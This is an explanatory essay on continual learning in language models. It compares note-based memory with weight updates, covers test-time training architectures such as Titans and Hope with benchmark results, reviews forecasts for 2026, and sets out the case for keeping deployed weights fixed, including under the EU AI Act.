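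*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that files and in-context learning probably can't replace changing the weights. The essay compares a language model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who can recall old memories and follow a conversation but can't form new memories. Such patients rely on diaries and whiteboards, much as agents rely on files. According to the essay, in-context learning probably recombines representations the model already has, whereas changing the weights could create new ones. The essay also gives a counterargument: aircraft fly without flapping their wings, so AI may not need to learn as brains do. Its claim about new representations is a conjecture, and in-context learning can do a great deal by recombining existing ones.

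### The memo and the frozen novice

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, state the argument more precisely. A model's output follows a distribution P(X | θ, C), where θ is the weights and C is the context, so a developer can change an agent's behaviour through C or through θ. Xu and colleagues call retrieved documents, saved notes and skill files a memo, because they all work through C. They count changes to θ, made by fine-tuning or adapters, as internalised memory.

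Proponents of this view compare the memo to a diary. A person who writes a lesson in a diary benefits only if a new situation reminds her of the entry and she consults it. Once she has absorbed the lesson, she can use it in any situation. The withholding test distinguishes these two cases in an AI system.

An agent that learns only through notes satisfies

θₜ = θ₀

for every session t, so it begins each session with the weights it had at the start. Xu and colleagues call such an agent a "frozen novice". One of their examples is Reflexion, an agent design that writes critiques of its own failures and rereads them later. After thousands of critiques the same model is doing the reading. The name refers to a 1981 study by Michelene Chi and colleagues, who found that physics novices group problems by surface features, such as the presence of an inclined plane, while experts group them by principles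 such as conservation of energy. Xu and colleagues argue that experts have reorganised what they know, which adding entries to a store doesn't do. They apply the same point to systems that use idle time to rewrite and condense their notes. The notes improve, and the weights stay as they were.

This is true of frozen weights by definition, and Xu and colleagues accept that the whole system can still improve a great deal. A frozen model may even apply an abstract rule that is new to it, if the rule is in its context. An agent at work normally has its notes, so the distinction matters in practice only when the search fails to find the right note or when a case needs a rule that no note contains. The paper's theorem is about new combinations of familiar things, where the second problem can arise.

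### The theorem

Suppose a hospital introduces a coding scheme that assigns an interaction code to every pair of drugs, and the scheme is newer than the model's training data. There are k drugs, so the number of pairs is

N = k(k − 1)/2

The agent has seen the correct code for n of these pairs and stored them. When someone asks about a stored pair, the system looks up the answer and gets it right. For any other pair, the software retrieves related examples and the frozen model tries to work out the code from them. The theorem assumes that its accuracy on these unseen pairs is at most ᾱ ("alpha-bar"), a number below 1. Over all pairs, accuracy can then be no higher than

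n/N + (1 − n/N) · ᾱ

If the hospital tolerates an error rate of δ, this has to reach 1 − δ. Solving for n gives the number of examples the store must contain:

n ≥ ((1 − δ − ᾱ)/(1 − ᾱ)) · k(k − 1)/2

With 100 drugs there are 4,950 pairs. If ᾱ is 0.6 and the target is 90%, the fraction is 0.3/0.4, or three-quarters, so the store needs at least 3,713 examples. With 200 drugs it would need 14,925, because doubling the number of drugs roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

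The result is very sensitive to ᾱ:

| Highest accuracy on unseen pairs (ᾱ) | Stored examples needed for 90% overall, with k = 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4,455 |
| 0.6 | 3,713 |
| 0.8 | 2,475 |
| 0.85 | 1,650 |
| 0.9 or higher | The bound requires none |

At 0.9, the frozen model already meets the target on pairs it has never seen, and the theorem implies nothing further about it. Whether a frozen model meets the target therefore depends on how well it infers the rule from examples in its context, which researchers can only find out by testing.

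For learning in the weights, the theorem gives a number of examples that is enough:

n = O((d · log(1/δ) + log(1/β))/δ)

Here d measures how flexible the family of candidate rules is, and β is the accepted chance that learning fails. The O means the formula omits a constant factor. The number of drugs doesn't appear directly, so if a simple rule generates all the codes, a learner could find it from few examples and apply it to every pair.

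If the missing constant were one and β were 5%, a family with d = 1 would need about 53 examples, and one with d = 100 would need about 2,300. For d = 1,000 the formula gives about 23,000, far more than the number of pairs that exist. The real constant could change these figures, but learning in the weights has a large advantage only when the rule is simple. If the hospital had assigned its codes arbitrarily, there would be no rule to find, so a trained model would have to memorise nearly all the pairs too.

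The formula also assumes that the true rule belongs to the family, that the examples are a random sample, and that the training method succeeds in finding a good rule. Ordinary fine-tuning comes with no such guarantee. Xu and colleagues cite a study by Ye and colleagues, who found that 90% of the parameter changes in supervised fine-tuning contributed nothing to the model's knowledge. The theorem therefore compares a learner that is assumed to succeed with a retrieval system whose ability to generalise is capped. It doesn't show which method is better in general, and Xu and colleagues don't claim that it does. In the experiments they review, different methods do better on different tasks.

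The paper's own constructed example shows how much the cap matters. Each concept is a number, and the answer for a pair is

(a · b + c) mod p

which means multiplying the two numbers, adding a hidden constant c, dividing by a prime p and keeping the remainder. Take p = 101. If 7 and 9 give 80, then c must be 17, because 63 + 17 = 80. A learner that knows the form of the rule needs just this one example to answer every other pair. But a frozen model that knew the form could do the same from one retrieved example, using a calculator if necessary, and the bound on retrieval would disappear. Xu and colleagues get their large gap by assuming that frozen models are poor at modular arithmetic. A model that can run code escapes that assumption.

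The revised paper also withdraws an earlier claim, argued from information theory, that structured rules in general leave a frozen model with a gap on unseen cases. The argument fails because two candidate rules can be hard to tell apart and still agree on almost every answer. A gap is guaranteed only under extra conditions, and where those don't hold, ᾱ has to be measured. The theorem still holds because it takes ᾱ as given, but there is now less reason to expect ᾱ to be low.

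### Longer windows, inferred rules and better search

Xu and colleagues accept that a longer context window could hold more examples and so raise ᾱ, and that the bound goes away once accuracy reaches the target. But they argue that a longer window does not help if the model can't use it, and cite a study by Norman Paulsen in which models with 128,000-token windows stopped benefiting at around 20,000 tokens. That figure will become outdated as models improve. They also argue that a longer window does not change the weights, so the model loses whatever it worked out from the examples once the examples are gone.

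Another objection is that large models already infer rules from context. Some theoretical work suggests that in-context learning is a hidden form of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights in training. If so, one could say the model is learning in the full sense. Xu and colleagues again reply that this learning lasts only as long as the examples stay in the context. This is correct, but it supports only their claim about persistence. A company that can keep the inferred rule in a file and load it every time may not care whether the rule is also in the weights.

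Learned retrieval, such as the trained router in *Memento-Skills*, is harder to classify. Xu and colleagues say that when a system keeps training its search policy on its own results, the policy is itself a lasting form of learning. This distinction is reasonable, but in making it they concede that part of a system can learn durably while its main model never changes. Their answer on performance is again conditional. Even perfect retrieval only supplies examples, so the bound holds if the model still cannot combine them, and it disappears if better examples let the model infer the rule.

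These answers leave the practical dispute to be settled by measurement. Xu and colleagues say their claim about performance would be false in any domain where a frozen system consistently matched an updated one on new combinations when both had the same experience and resources, but they have not run that comparison on a frontier model.

### Notes at once, weights later

Most people who want weights to change also want to keep external memory, and they often cite the brain as an example. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that people need two learning systems because one system cannot learn both quickly and safely. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly records new experiences in groups of neurons that overlap little, which keeps the experiences fairly separate. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns slowly and spreads what it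 learns over many shared connections. This lets it pick up general patterns, but a sudden large change could damage what those connections already encode. The hippocampus therefore replays experiences, often during sleep, and the neocortex absorbs them gradually.

In the AI version, external memory takes the place of the hippocampus and the weights take the place of the neocortex. Transformer says current language models have nothing that does what the hippocampus does, because their notes sit in a separate database. Xu and colleagues instead hold that a store of notes already does the fast half of the job, and that the missing part is the slow transfer into the weights. The analogy explains why a designer might want two systems, but it is not evidence that the transfer will work in a language model.

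Two dozen researchers have turned the idea into a general design, which grew out of an October 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin et al., 2026) describes its three parts. The core model holds general knowledge and skills, working memory holds what the current task requires, and long-term memory keeps facts, events and experiences for later. While the agent is in use, it retrieves from long-term memory and stores new experiences there, but the core model does not change. Occasionally, when the agent is idle and has gathered enough experience, it replays what it has stored and trains the core model on the useful parts. It also compresses its long-term memory and discards some of it.

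Dorovatas and colleagues think each method fails alone. A store that only grows becomes unwieldy, and heavy compression may lose something important. A frozen core also can't adapt if the world or the user's needs change fundamentally. But frequent weight updates cause forgetting and unstable training, and can leave a network less able to learn. Consolidating rarely should limit this damage. Consolidation is meant to make the core model generally more capable rather than to memorise the whole store. It should also make the agent more efficient, because the agent no longer has to look up what it has absorbed. Their paper is a conceptual proposal and leaves open how the system should decide what to store, retrieve and consolidate.

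The coding agent that keeps its timestamps in UTC shows how the division might work. That rule applies to one project and could change tomorrow, so it should stay in the memory file. But suppose the agent has fixed several hundred date bugs for many clients and has become better at recognising their causes. No single note contains this skill. The developer could take the successful sessions, remove the clients' details, train an adapter on those sessions overnight, and keep the adapter only if it improved results on bugs the agent had not seen.

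Xu and colleagues recommend much the same arrangement. They would keep raw, personal and short-lived information in external memory and put lasting updates in separate adapters that an operator can switch off. Consolidation could carry hostile text from external memory into the weights, so they want a record of where each training example came from. They also want saved versions to restore and tests that block an update if the model gets worse. Until an update passes, the agent should keep relying on retrieval. They acknowledge that nobody has made this reliable at the scale of the largest models, and that it is hard to tell which experiences are worth learning from, or whether a model has learned a skill rather than just memorised its examples.

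A commercial version might start with large companies. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that a firm could pay for its own copy of a model's weights, which the provider would keep training on the firm's code, documents and internal messages. Such a model would combine general ability with something like an experienced employee's knowledge of the firm.

### Was 2026 the year?

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted on the No Priors podcast that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" during 2026, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that the problem was easier than it looked.

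The prediction has not come true if it means models that learn from use by changing their weights. In August 2026, Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* described continual learning as still "entirely explicit", with software putting text files into an agent's context. That year's improvements to memory in ChatGPT and Claude also worked this way. Douglas's wording doesn't mention weights, so on a looser reading those improvements could be called satisfying. They still fall well short of the standard that Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, described to Transformer. He said that a system with human-level learning would gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and absorb the result without overwriting old memories.

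Research moved further than products did. On 27 October, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research published a method that closely resembles the hybrid proposals. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model takes in new information during a "wake" phase and holds it in fast, temporary memory. In a "sleep" phase, it stops taking input and transfers that information into previously unused weights, so new facts don't have to overwrite old ones. It then generates practice examples that mix different subjects and trains on the ones that pass a filter. Google has not said that any of its products use this method.

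In November, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other US universities reported that a 27-billion-parameter model had edited its own weights. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that, in the best result, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 maths problems the model had not seen. Continual learning aims to accumulate gains, but each session started again from the original weights, so these gains did not build on each other. The newspaper found no independent replication.

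Patel's own forecasts were more cautious. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. One of the writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, replied that he gave even odds for the end of 2028, because he expected AI to be speeding up AI research by then. In December 2025 Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that companies would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026. He expected it to be real progress, but thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. That forecast came closer to what happened than Douglas's prediction, although the clearest progress in changing the weights was in research papers.

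Amodei's emphasis has shifted more than Patel's. By February 2026, Amodei doubted that AI needs continual learning. Patel kept his position, and by August he had moved on to the consequences of continual learning. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), he argues that businesses will find it harder to change supplier once a model has built up experience of their work.

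## The view that memory belongs inside the architecture

In most proposals for changing the weights, someone gathers experience while the model is in use and trains on it afterwards. Other researchers want a network that updates part of itself as it reads, following rules it learned in training. The part that changes may be a grid of numbers or a small network, and its size doesn't depend on the length of the text. Recurrent networks worked like this before transformers replaced them, and newer versions are now part of some large language models.

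### Writing to a fixed-size memory

In a transformer's KV cache, each key acts as a label and each value is the content stored under that label. A later token produces a query, and attention compares the query with every stored key to decide which values to use. Linear attention doesn't keep the list. It adds each pair to a single matrix S, which starts at zero:

S ← S + vkᵀ

Here vkᵀ is the grid of numbers made by multiplying every entry of the value v by every entry of the key k. The layer looks something up by multiplying S by the query.

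Suppose a text contains the sentence "The shop has 3 bicycles" and later "The shop has 5 bicycles", and both produce the same unit-length key k. For simplicity, let each value be a single number. After the first sentence, S = 3kᵀ, and looking up k gives 3 because kᵀk = 1. After the second, S = 3kᵀ + 5kᵀ = 8kᵀ, so looking up k gives 8, which appears nowhere in the text.

The delta rule fixes this by checking what the memory already returns for the key and storing only the difference:

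S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

The number β sets how much of the error each write corrects. With β = 1, the first write again gives 3. At the second write, the memory returns 3, the error is 2, and S becomes 3kᵀ + 2kᵀ = 5kᵀ, which reads back as 5. With β = 0.5, the two readings are 1.5 and 3.25, so the memory moves towards new information more slowly.

Many designs also shrink S a little before each write, so that old material fades. State-space layers such as Mamba 2 similarly shrink a fixed-size state by an amount that depends on the current token, then add the new input. Gated DeltaNet combines this kind of decay with the delta rule, using one decay factor for the whole memory. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that Kimi Delta Attention, a later version, has a separate factor for each dimension of the key, so it can preserve some features while quickly forgetting others.

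### What a fixed-size memory must discard

The matrix S saves a lot of space. If keys and values each contain 128 numbers, a KV cache grows by 256 numbers per token in each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer). S has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, as many as the cache holds after 64 tokens. After 128,000 tokens, the cache is 2,000 times larger than S, and ordinary attention has to read all of it to produce each new token.

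But S can keep at most 128 keys completely separate, because a space with 128 dimensions has only 128 directions at right angles to one another. Beyond that, keys overlap and their values interfere. Suppose the key for helmets overlaps the key for bicycles by 0.6, and the layer stores 3 bicycles and then 5 helmets. Under linear attention, the bicycle count reads back as 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 6. Under the delta rule, the helmet count reads back exactly, but the bicycle count still changes from 3 to 4.92. A good update rule can control which information is lost, but it can't prevent loss once there are more unrelated facts than dimensions.

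*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models with 3 billion parameters could retrieve a pass key hidden in a long text. One model was a transformer with full attention. The others had attention layers that covered only the latest 8,000 tokens. Some of these also had a recurrent memory, and one, TTT-E2E, updated its own weights.

| Share of pass keys found | 8K tokens | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
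|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Windowed attention only | 100% | 50% | 26% | 13% | 7% |
| With Mamba 2 | 99% | 49% | 26% | 13% | 7% |
| With Gated DeltaNet | 100% | 50% | 26% | 13% | 7% |
| TTT-E2E | 100% | 46% | 24% | 13% | 6% |

The last 8,000 tokens make up 50% of a 16,000-token text, 25% of a 32,000-token text and about 6% of a 128,000-token text. The lower four rows follow those shares closely, which suggests that the models found the key when it was inside the window and almost never when it was outside. The compressed memory did not help with this kind of exact recall.

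Such memories can sometimes hold a pass key, though. In *Titans* (2025), a model with DeltaNet layers found 71.4% of the pass keys in 16,000 tokens. Models that always have an attention window may not learn to rely on their recurrent memory for details. Still, the experiment shows why few developers have given up ordinary attention entirely.

### Large models that mix the two

A hybrid model uses linear attention or state-space layers for most of its depth and ordinary attention in the rest. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is to run more efficiently while preserving retrieval from long texts. Tandon and colleagues name two large-scale tests of the idea: Nemotron-H, which uses Mamba 2, and Kimi Linear, which builds on Gated DeltaNet. *HydraHead* (2026) cites two newer hybrids, Nemotron 3 Super and Olmo Hybrid.

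These models show that recurrent state works in large systems, but their developers use it mainly to process long inputs more efficiently. The recurrent layers carry a summary through the current text, while the attention layers still keep a cache that grows with the text. Neither the summary nor the cache carries over to later sessions unless the software saves it.

### Training a small network on every token

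The matrix S can store only simple associations. Test-time training layers, which Yu Sun and colleagues introduced for language models in 2024, replace it with a small neural network f whose weights W serve as the memory. Each token becomes a training example in which the network must produce the value when given the key. The loss, a measure of its error, is

ℓ(W) = ½‖f(k; W) − v‖²

The layer computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves W a short way in the opposite direction. For later tokens, the layer retrieves from memory by passing a query through the updated network.

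If f is a matrix W, the gradient is (Wk − v)kᵀ. Subtracting β times this from W gives W + β(v − Wk)kᵀ, which is the delta rule. The delta rule is therefore a form of training, with one small gradient step per token. Tandon and colleagues note that computing every gradient at the starting weights gives linear attention instead. Solving the same prediction problem by keeping all the examples and comparing each query with them gives ordinary attention.

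Before use, ordinary training sets the memory's starting weights and the projections that turn tokens into keys, values and queries. During use, the projections stay fixed and only the memory changes.

Titans builds on this with a memory several layers deep and a more elaborate update. Its designers treat the gradient as a measure of surprise, because the gradient is large when the memory predicts a value badly. In the bicycle example the error is 3 at the first mention and 2 at the second. If the text then repeats that there are 5 bicycles, the error is zero and the memory doesn't change. The full update has two steps:

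u ← ηu − θ∇ℓ(M)

M ← (1 − α)M + u

M stands for the memory's weights and ∇ℓ(M) for the gradient. In these two equations θ is a step size, as in the Titans paper, not the model's weights. The first line adds momentum, which carries part of the previous update forward in u, so the tokens after a surprising phrase also change the memory, even if they are easy to predict. The second line adds decay, with α setting how much of the old memory fades. The network learns to choose η, θ and α from the current token.

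One version of Titans reads text in segments. Before each segment, it queries the memory and places the results in front of the segment as extra tokens, so ordinary attention can use them. This version found a number in 16,000 tokens of text 97.4% of the time, compared with 80.2% for the memory module without attention. Mamba 2, DeltaNet and an earlier test-time training layer all scored below 6%. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that the largest Titans experiment used 760 million parameters and 30 billion training tokens, both very small by the standards of commercial models.

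Google's team did not release code, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, built their own version of Titans and tested it on filling in masked words, forecasting time series and recommending products. It did not always beat established methods, which they blame on cutting the input into chunks, but the memory module consistently improved results over attention alone. The replication therefore supports the memory module more than the whole design. They did not try to reproduce the long-text results, which are the main reason for interest in Titans.

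### Do these layers really memorise?

Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, found that memorising keys and values better often doesn't help a test-time training layer. When they let a trained model take more gradient steps per update, the memory fitted its keys and values more closely, but the model did worse at its task. Closer fitting should have helped if the layer works by memorising keys and values.

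They then retrained models from scratch with the update reversed, so that every step made the fit worse. Neither this change nor looking up keys in place of queries harmed a language model's predictions. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, was 16.43 with normal updates, 16.19 with reversed updates, and 16.18 with keys in place of queries.

The language model in this test used a loss whose normal step adds vkᵀ to the memory, so a reversed step subtracts it. In the bicycle example, the memory would then store −3 instead of 3, and the surrounding layers can learn to flip the sign because they are trained with the memory. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that when the memory network ends in a plain linear layer, its output has the form of linear attention with learned keys, values and queries. Reducing the whole mechanism to a standard linear attention layer raised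 their language model's perplexity by only 0.87.

This result undercuts the idea that a layer must be learning in some deeper way because it runs gradient descent. The layer still carries information forward, since linear attention does that too. The result also doesn't cover designs that train on the model's real task, predicting the next token.

### Learning from the text itself

Tandon and colleagues built such a design, called end-to-end test-time training (TTT-E2E). It starts from a transformer whose attention sees only the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, the model measures how well it predicted them and takes a gradient step on some of its ordinary weights, but only on feed-forward layers in the last quarter of its blocks. Each of those blocks also has a second feed-forward layer that stays frozen, to protect what the model learned in training.

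A model trained in the usual way would gain little from this, because its training didn't prepare its weights to be updated. Tandon and colleagues therefore simulate the updates during training. The model updates its weights as it reads a training text, and an outer training loop adjusts the starting weights to improve the predictions made after those updates. Differentiating through the updates requires taking gradients of gradients, which made training 3.4 times slower than for an ordinary transformer on texts of 8,000 tokens.

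The comparison between TTT-E2E and six alternatives, including full attention, Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, used models with 3 billion parameters trained on 164 billion tokens. At 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E predicted text slightly better than full attention and processed the input 2.7 times faster. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet fell further behind full attention as the text grew longer. But TTT-E2E found only 6% of the pass keys at 128,000 tokens, so it could use a long book to predict the next word but usually could not quote a random string from it.

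It is less clear how much of this advantage comes from memory. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) points out that TTT-E2E is already ahead of the ordinary transformer before its first update, when it can't have learned anything from the text. The paper also calculates that TTT-E2E carries about 51.6% more state per sequence at 8,000 tokens, so the memories being compared aren't the same size.

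Tandon and colleagues also noticed the early lead. They suggest that weights which will soon change can specialise in the next thousand tokens, while fixed weights have to suit the whole text. The early lead would then come from the weights being due for an update rather than from remembering earlier text. But the updates must also carry information forward, because the same windowed transformer had the worst predictions of all at 128,000 tokens without them and the best with them.

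### Blocks that change at different speeds

In an ordinary transformer, attention takes in each new token immediately, while the feed-forward layers stay fixed during use. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) proposes filling the gap between these extremes with a continuum memory system, a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different rates. One block might update every 512 tokens and another every 2,048. Each block adds up its gradients over its interval and applies them in one step. If a fast block overwrites something, a slower one may still hold it.

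The full design, Hope, puts this chain after a modified Titans memory. In Titans, fixed projections determine the keys and values. Hope replaces most of its projections, including those that set how fast to learn and how much to forget, with small memories that also update during use. A second version, Hope-Attention, keeps ordinary attention and adds only the chain of blocks.

Behrouz and colleagues trained language models from scratch at two sizes. At 760 million parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens, Hope averaged 52.3% on eight tests of common sense and language understanding, compared with 51.7% for Titans and 50.1% for a standard transformer. The first row below gives the results for 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. At that size, Samba, a hybrid of attention and recurrent layers, scored 54.5%. The other rows come from separate tests of recall.

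| Test | Transformer | Titans | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense and language, average of eight tests | 53.4% | 56.8% | 58.0% |
| Finding a pass key in 16,000 tokens | 79.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Finding a number in 16,000 tokens | 94.2% | 75.4% | 78.2% |
| Finding a long random identifier in 16,000 tokens | 40.8% | 21.2% | 24.8% |
| Finding the right one of several similar keys in 16,000 tokens | 61.4% | 8.2% | 14.8% |
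| Extracting details from web pages (SWDE) | 71.4% | 60.8% | 65.9% |
| Extracting details from regulatory documents (FDA) | 67.3% | 37.6% | 41.9% |

Ordinary attention does best when the model has to pick out one exact detail among many, except on the pass key. That exception may be due to a weak baseline, because the full-attention model in Tandon and colleagues' test found nearly every pass key in much longer texts. Hope-Attention did about as well as the transformer on the harder searches, scoring 60.8% on the similar keys and 42.4% on the identifier. The new blocks can therefore be used alongside attention without reducing its recall.

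The best argument for internal state in the Hope results comes from a much simpler task, deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. A person can do this by remembering one bit and flipping it whenever a one appears. On two sets of strings, the transformer scored 46.4% and 0%, while Hope scored 100% on both. An older design, the long short-term memory network, also scored 100% on both, but it has to process text one token at a time during training, while most of Hope's training can run in parallel. A larger KV cache doesn't automatically give a model the ability to keep a running tally, which is different from the ability to store many facts.

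### Learning two languages in a row

The experiment closest to continual learning used Manchu, a nearly extinct language of northeastern China, and Kalamang, spoken by a small community in Indonesian Papua. Behrouz and colleagues put material on each language in the models' context and asked them to translate phrases into English. The models either learned and were tested on each language separately, or learned the two in sequence before translating from both.

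The baseline was ordinary in-context learning, and the alternatives added one, two or three levels of updating memory. With a single language, all the alternatives did about as well as the baseline or better. When the languages came in sequence, the baseline fell back almost to its pretrained performance. Each extra level of memory reduced this drop, and the model with three levels nearly matched the baseline's single-language performance.

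The result suggests that the blocks can hold rules of grammar and vocabulary as well as isolated facts. It is most informative if the first language's material was still in the baseline's context window during the test, since the drop would be unsurprising otherwise. Two languages are also a very short sequence by the standards of continual learning.

In another experiment, Behrouz and colleagues converted pretrained Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, to Hope and trained them on 15 billion more tokens. The models then had to sort customer queries and encyclopedia entries into categories that arrived in stages. Hope beat two methods designed for continual learning. It also beat in-context learning in a Llama model with the same extra training, so the improvement probably comes from the updating blocks. Converting an existing model is also more practical for developers than training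 a new one.

Removing the continuum memory from Hope raised its average perplexity from 12.24 to 13.04 and lowered its accuracy on reasoning tests from 58.1% to 57.3%. Both changes are modest, so much of Hope's advantage as a language model comes from its modified Titans memory. Behrouz and colleagues say they have not solved catastrophic forgetting, which they regard as a natural result of compressing information into limited space. Gabe Goodhart, who works on open AI at IBM, agreed that the results don't resolve forgetting but thought spreading updates over several timescales could reduce it.

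### Later and larger tests

Work published in 2026 has mostly refined the update rules, still on fairly small models. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch. Its method matched earlier ones at predicting text and found more than 90% of pass keys in texts eight times longer than its training texts. The models in *ParaTTT* (2026) came within a point of Gated DeltaNet on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, but at 1.3 billion parameters ordinary attention still led. *VisionHOPE* (2026) adapted Hope's self-modifying module to images and controlled the size of each step to keep the updates stable. This helps with the engineering but doesn't test Hope's claims about language.

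*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) reports the largest gains on existing models. It further trains four released models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, so that one matrix in selected feed-forward layers can change as the model reads a prompt. Each update trains the matrix to predict the model's own internal state at the next token. Scores on RULER, a set of long-text tests, rose by 2.9 to 4.1 points, averaged over texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. An earlier method that rewrites the same matrix in place gave no improvement on RULER under matched conditions, so the choice of prediction target matters a great deal.

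### One continuum from context to weights

Behrouz and colleagues conclude that context and weights are two ends of one range, differing in how often they change and how long they keep information. On this view, pretraining is in-context learning with the whole training set as the context. A developer then has no reason to choose between notes and weight updates, because a model could have many levels of memory between them.

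The best mathematical support for this view comes from results that treat in-context learning as implicit gradient descent. Suppose a prompt contains two examples, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and the model must predict the output for 3. One way to learn the rule is to fit a single weight w so that wx predicts y. At w = 0, the gradient of the squared error ½Σ(wx − y)² is −(2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = −10. One step with a learning rate of 0.2 gives w = 2, so the prediction for 3 is 6.

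Linear attention reaches the same answer without changing any trained weight. It uses 1 and 2 as keys and 2 and 4 as values, so S = 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10. The query 3 returns 30, and scaling by 0.2 gives 6. In general the two calculations are the same sum:

η Σ yᵢ(xᵢᵀx)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the examples, x is the new input and η is the step size. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues described this construction in 2022 and found that small linear-attention transformers trained on such problems behaved much as the construction predicts.

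The match is exact only for linear attention and simple regression. Most language models use a different form of attention on far messier tasks, and it is an open question whether they do anything like gradient descent in those cases. But the example weakens Xu and colleagues' sharp division between changing the context and changing the weights, because here reading examples and training on them amount to the same calculation. Liu and colleagues' theorem makes the connection in the other direction, by rewriting layers that train during use as a form of attention.

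### When the sequence ends

The usual reply is that the two ends of the range still differ in how long changes last. A trained weight remains for the next user, whereas a test-time update normally lasts only until the text ends. Behrouz and colleagues themselves class test-time training as in-context learning, because what the model learned does not persist once the context is gone. Ouyang and colleagues restore the original matrix after every test question.

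A model that resets in this way is still stateless between calls, because its weights start each call at the same values. If the bicycle text comes in one session and the question in the next, the model fails the withholding test, as an ordinary transformer does.

The provider could save the updated weights and load them for the next session. The system would then be stateful, and the shop's assistant could answer 5 without seeing the text again. The saved state would also stay the same size after a year of use, while a folder of transcripts would grow. But a separate set of weights for each customer would make it harder to serve many customers together, as *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out.

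Like an adapter, the saved state would be unreadable to people and usable only with the model that produced it. Deleting all of one customer's information would also be difficult, because values with overlapping keys mix together.

How well these memories would work over many unrelated sessions is also uncertain. The longest test in *Nested Learning* used BABILong, which scatters facts through a long text and asks questions that combine them. Hope maintained its performance at 10 million tokens, roughly what a person could read in three months of full-time work, but only after fine-tuning for the task. Without fine-tuning, its scores could fall sharply. A year of work would bring new subjects, changed rules and mistakes to correct, and the memory would have to handle them all in the same fixed space.

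According to Behrouz and colleagues, a model loses what it learned in a context when that context ends because nothing transfers it from the levels that change quickly to those that last. In Hope, ordinary training sets the starting values of the fast memories, but nothing a user teaches the model changes those values. Behrouz and Mirrokni later published a wake-and-sleep method meant to add that transfer.

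## The view that deployed weights should stay fixed between releases

Some people who want AI systems to improve with experience would still keep a model's weights fixed while customers are using it. The developer could train a new version on what it learned from use, but would finish training and test the result before release. Their argument is about assurance, the evidence that a system will behave acceptably, so it would hold even if learning in the weights produced better work than notes do.

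### What a test of fixed weights can establish

Suppose a hospital's drug assistant answers 3,000 test questions without a dangerous error. If p is the true rate of such errors, the chance of seeing none in n independent questions is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so the hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.1%. The calculation assumes that the test questions resemble the ones staff will ask, and that staff will use the same weights that were tested. If the model trains on each day's conversations, the result describes the model as it was on the first day, which is the problem Yejin Choi warned about. Repeating the test every night would take more than a million answers a year, and 50 times as many if each of 50 wards had its own learning copy.

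Fixed weights also make failures easier to study. An investigator who has the original request can send it a hundred times and count how often the error recurs, since the reply may differ each time. If the weights have changed since the failure, she needs a copy of the old weights, and a system that updates after every conversation would have to keep many copies.

If a release is faulty, the operator can go back to the previous version, whose behavior it already knows. When every hospital runs the same weights, a fault reported by one can be checked for at the others, but a bad release also affects all of them at once.

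Gabe Goodhart argued for fixed weights in an interview with his employer, IBM: "Modern AI relies on static weights to build trust." He expects a system that worked yesterday to work today, and he worries that a model that keeps learning could behave differently for different users, affecting both security and consistency. In the same interview, though, he said that careful deployment could produce models that learn with the people who use them.

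Even with frozen weights, users don't always get the same model. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Centre on Regulation in Europe, CERRE, 2026) describes how providers commonly compare versions by sending a random selection of users to the new one. Each version is still fixed, so the provider can work out afterwards which one produced a given answer.

### How EU law treats systems that keep learning

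The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems. These include job-applicant screening software and some AI in medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements including those on accuracy, data and human oversight.

The Act defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system is on the market or in use that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider had it assessed. A substantially modified system legally counts as new and needs another assessment. CERRE notes that under the EU's general product guidance, the provider need not repeat tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect.

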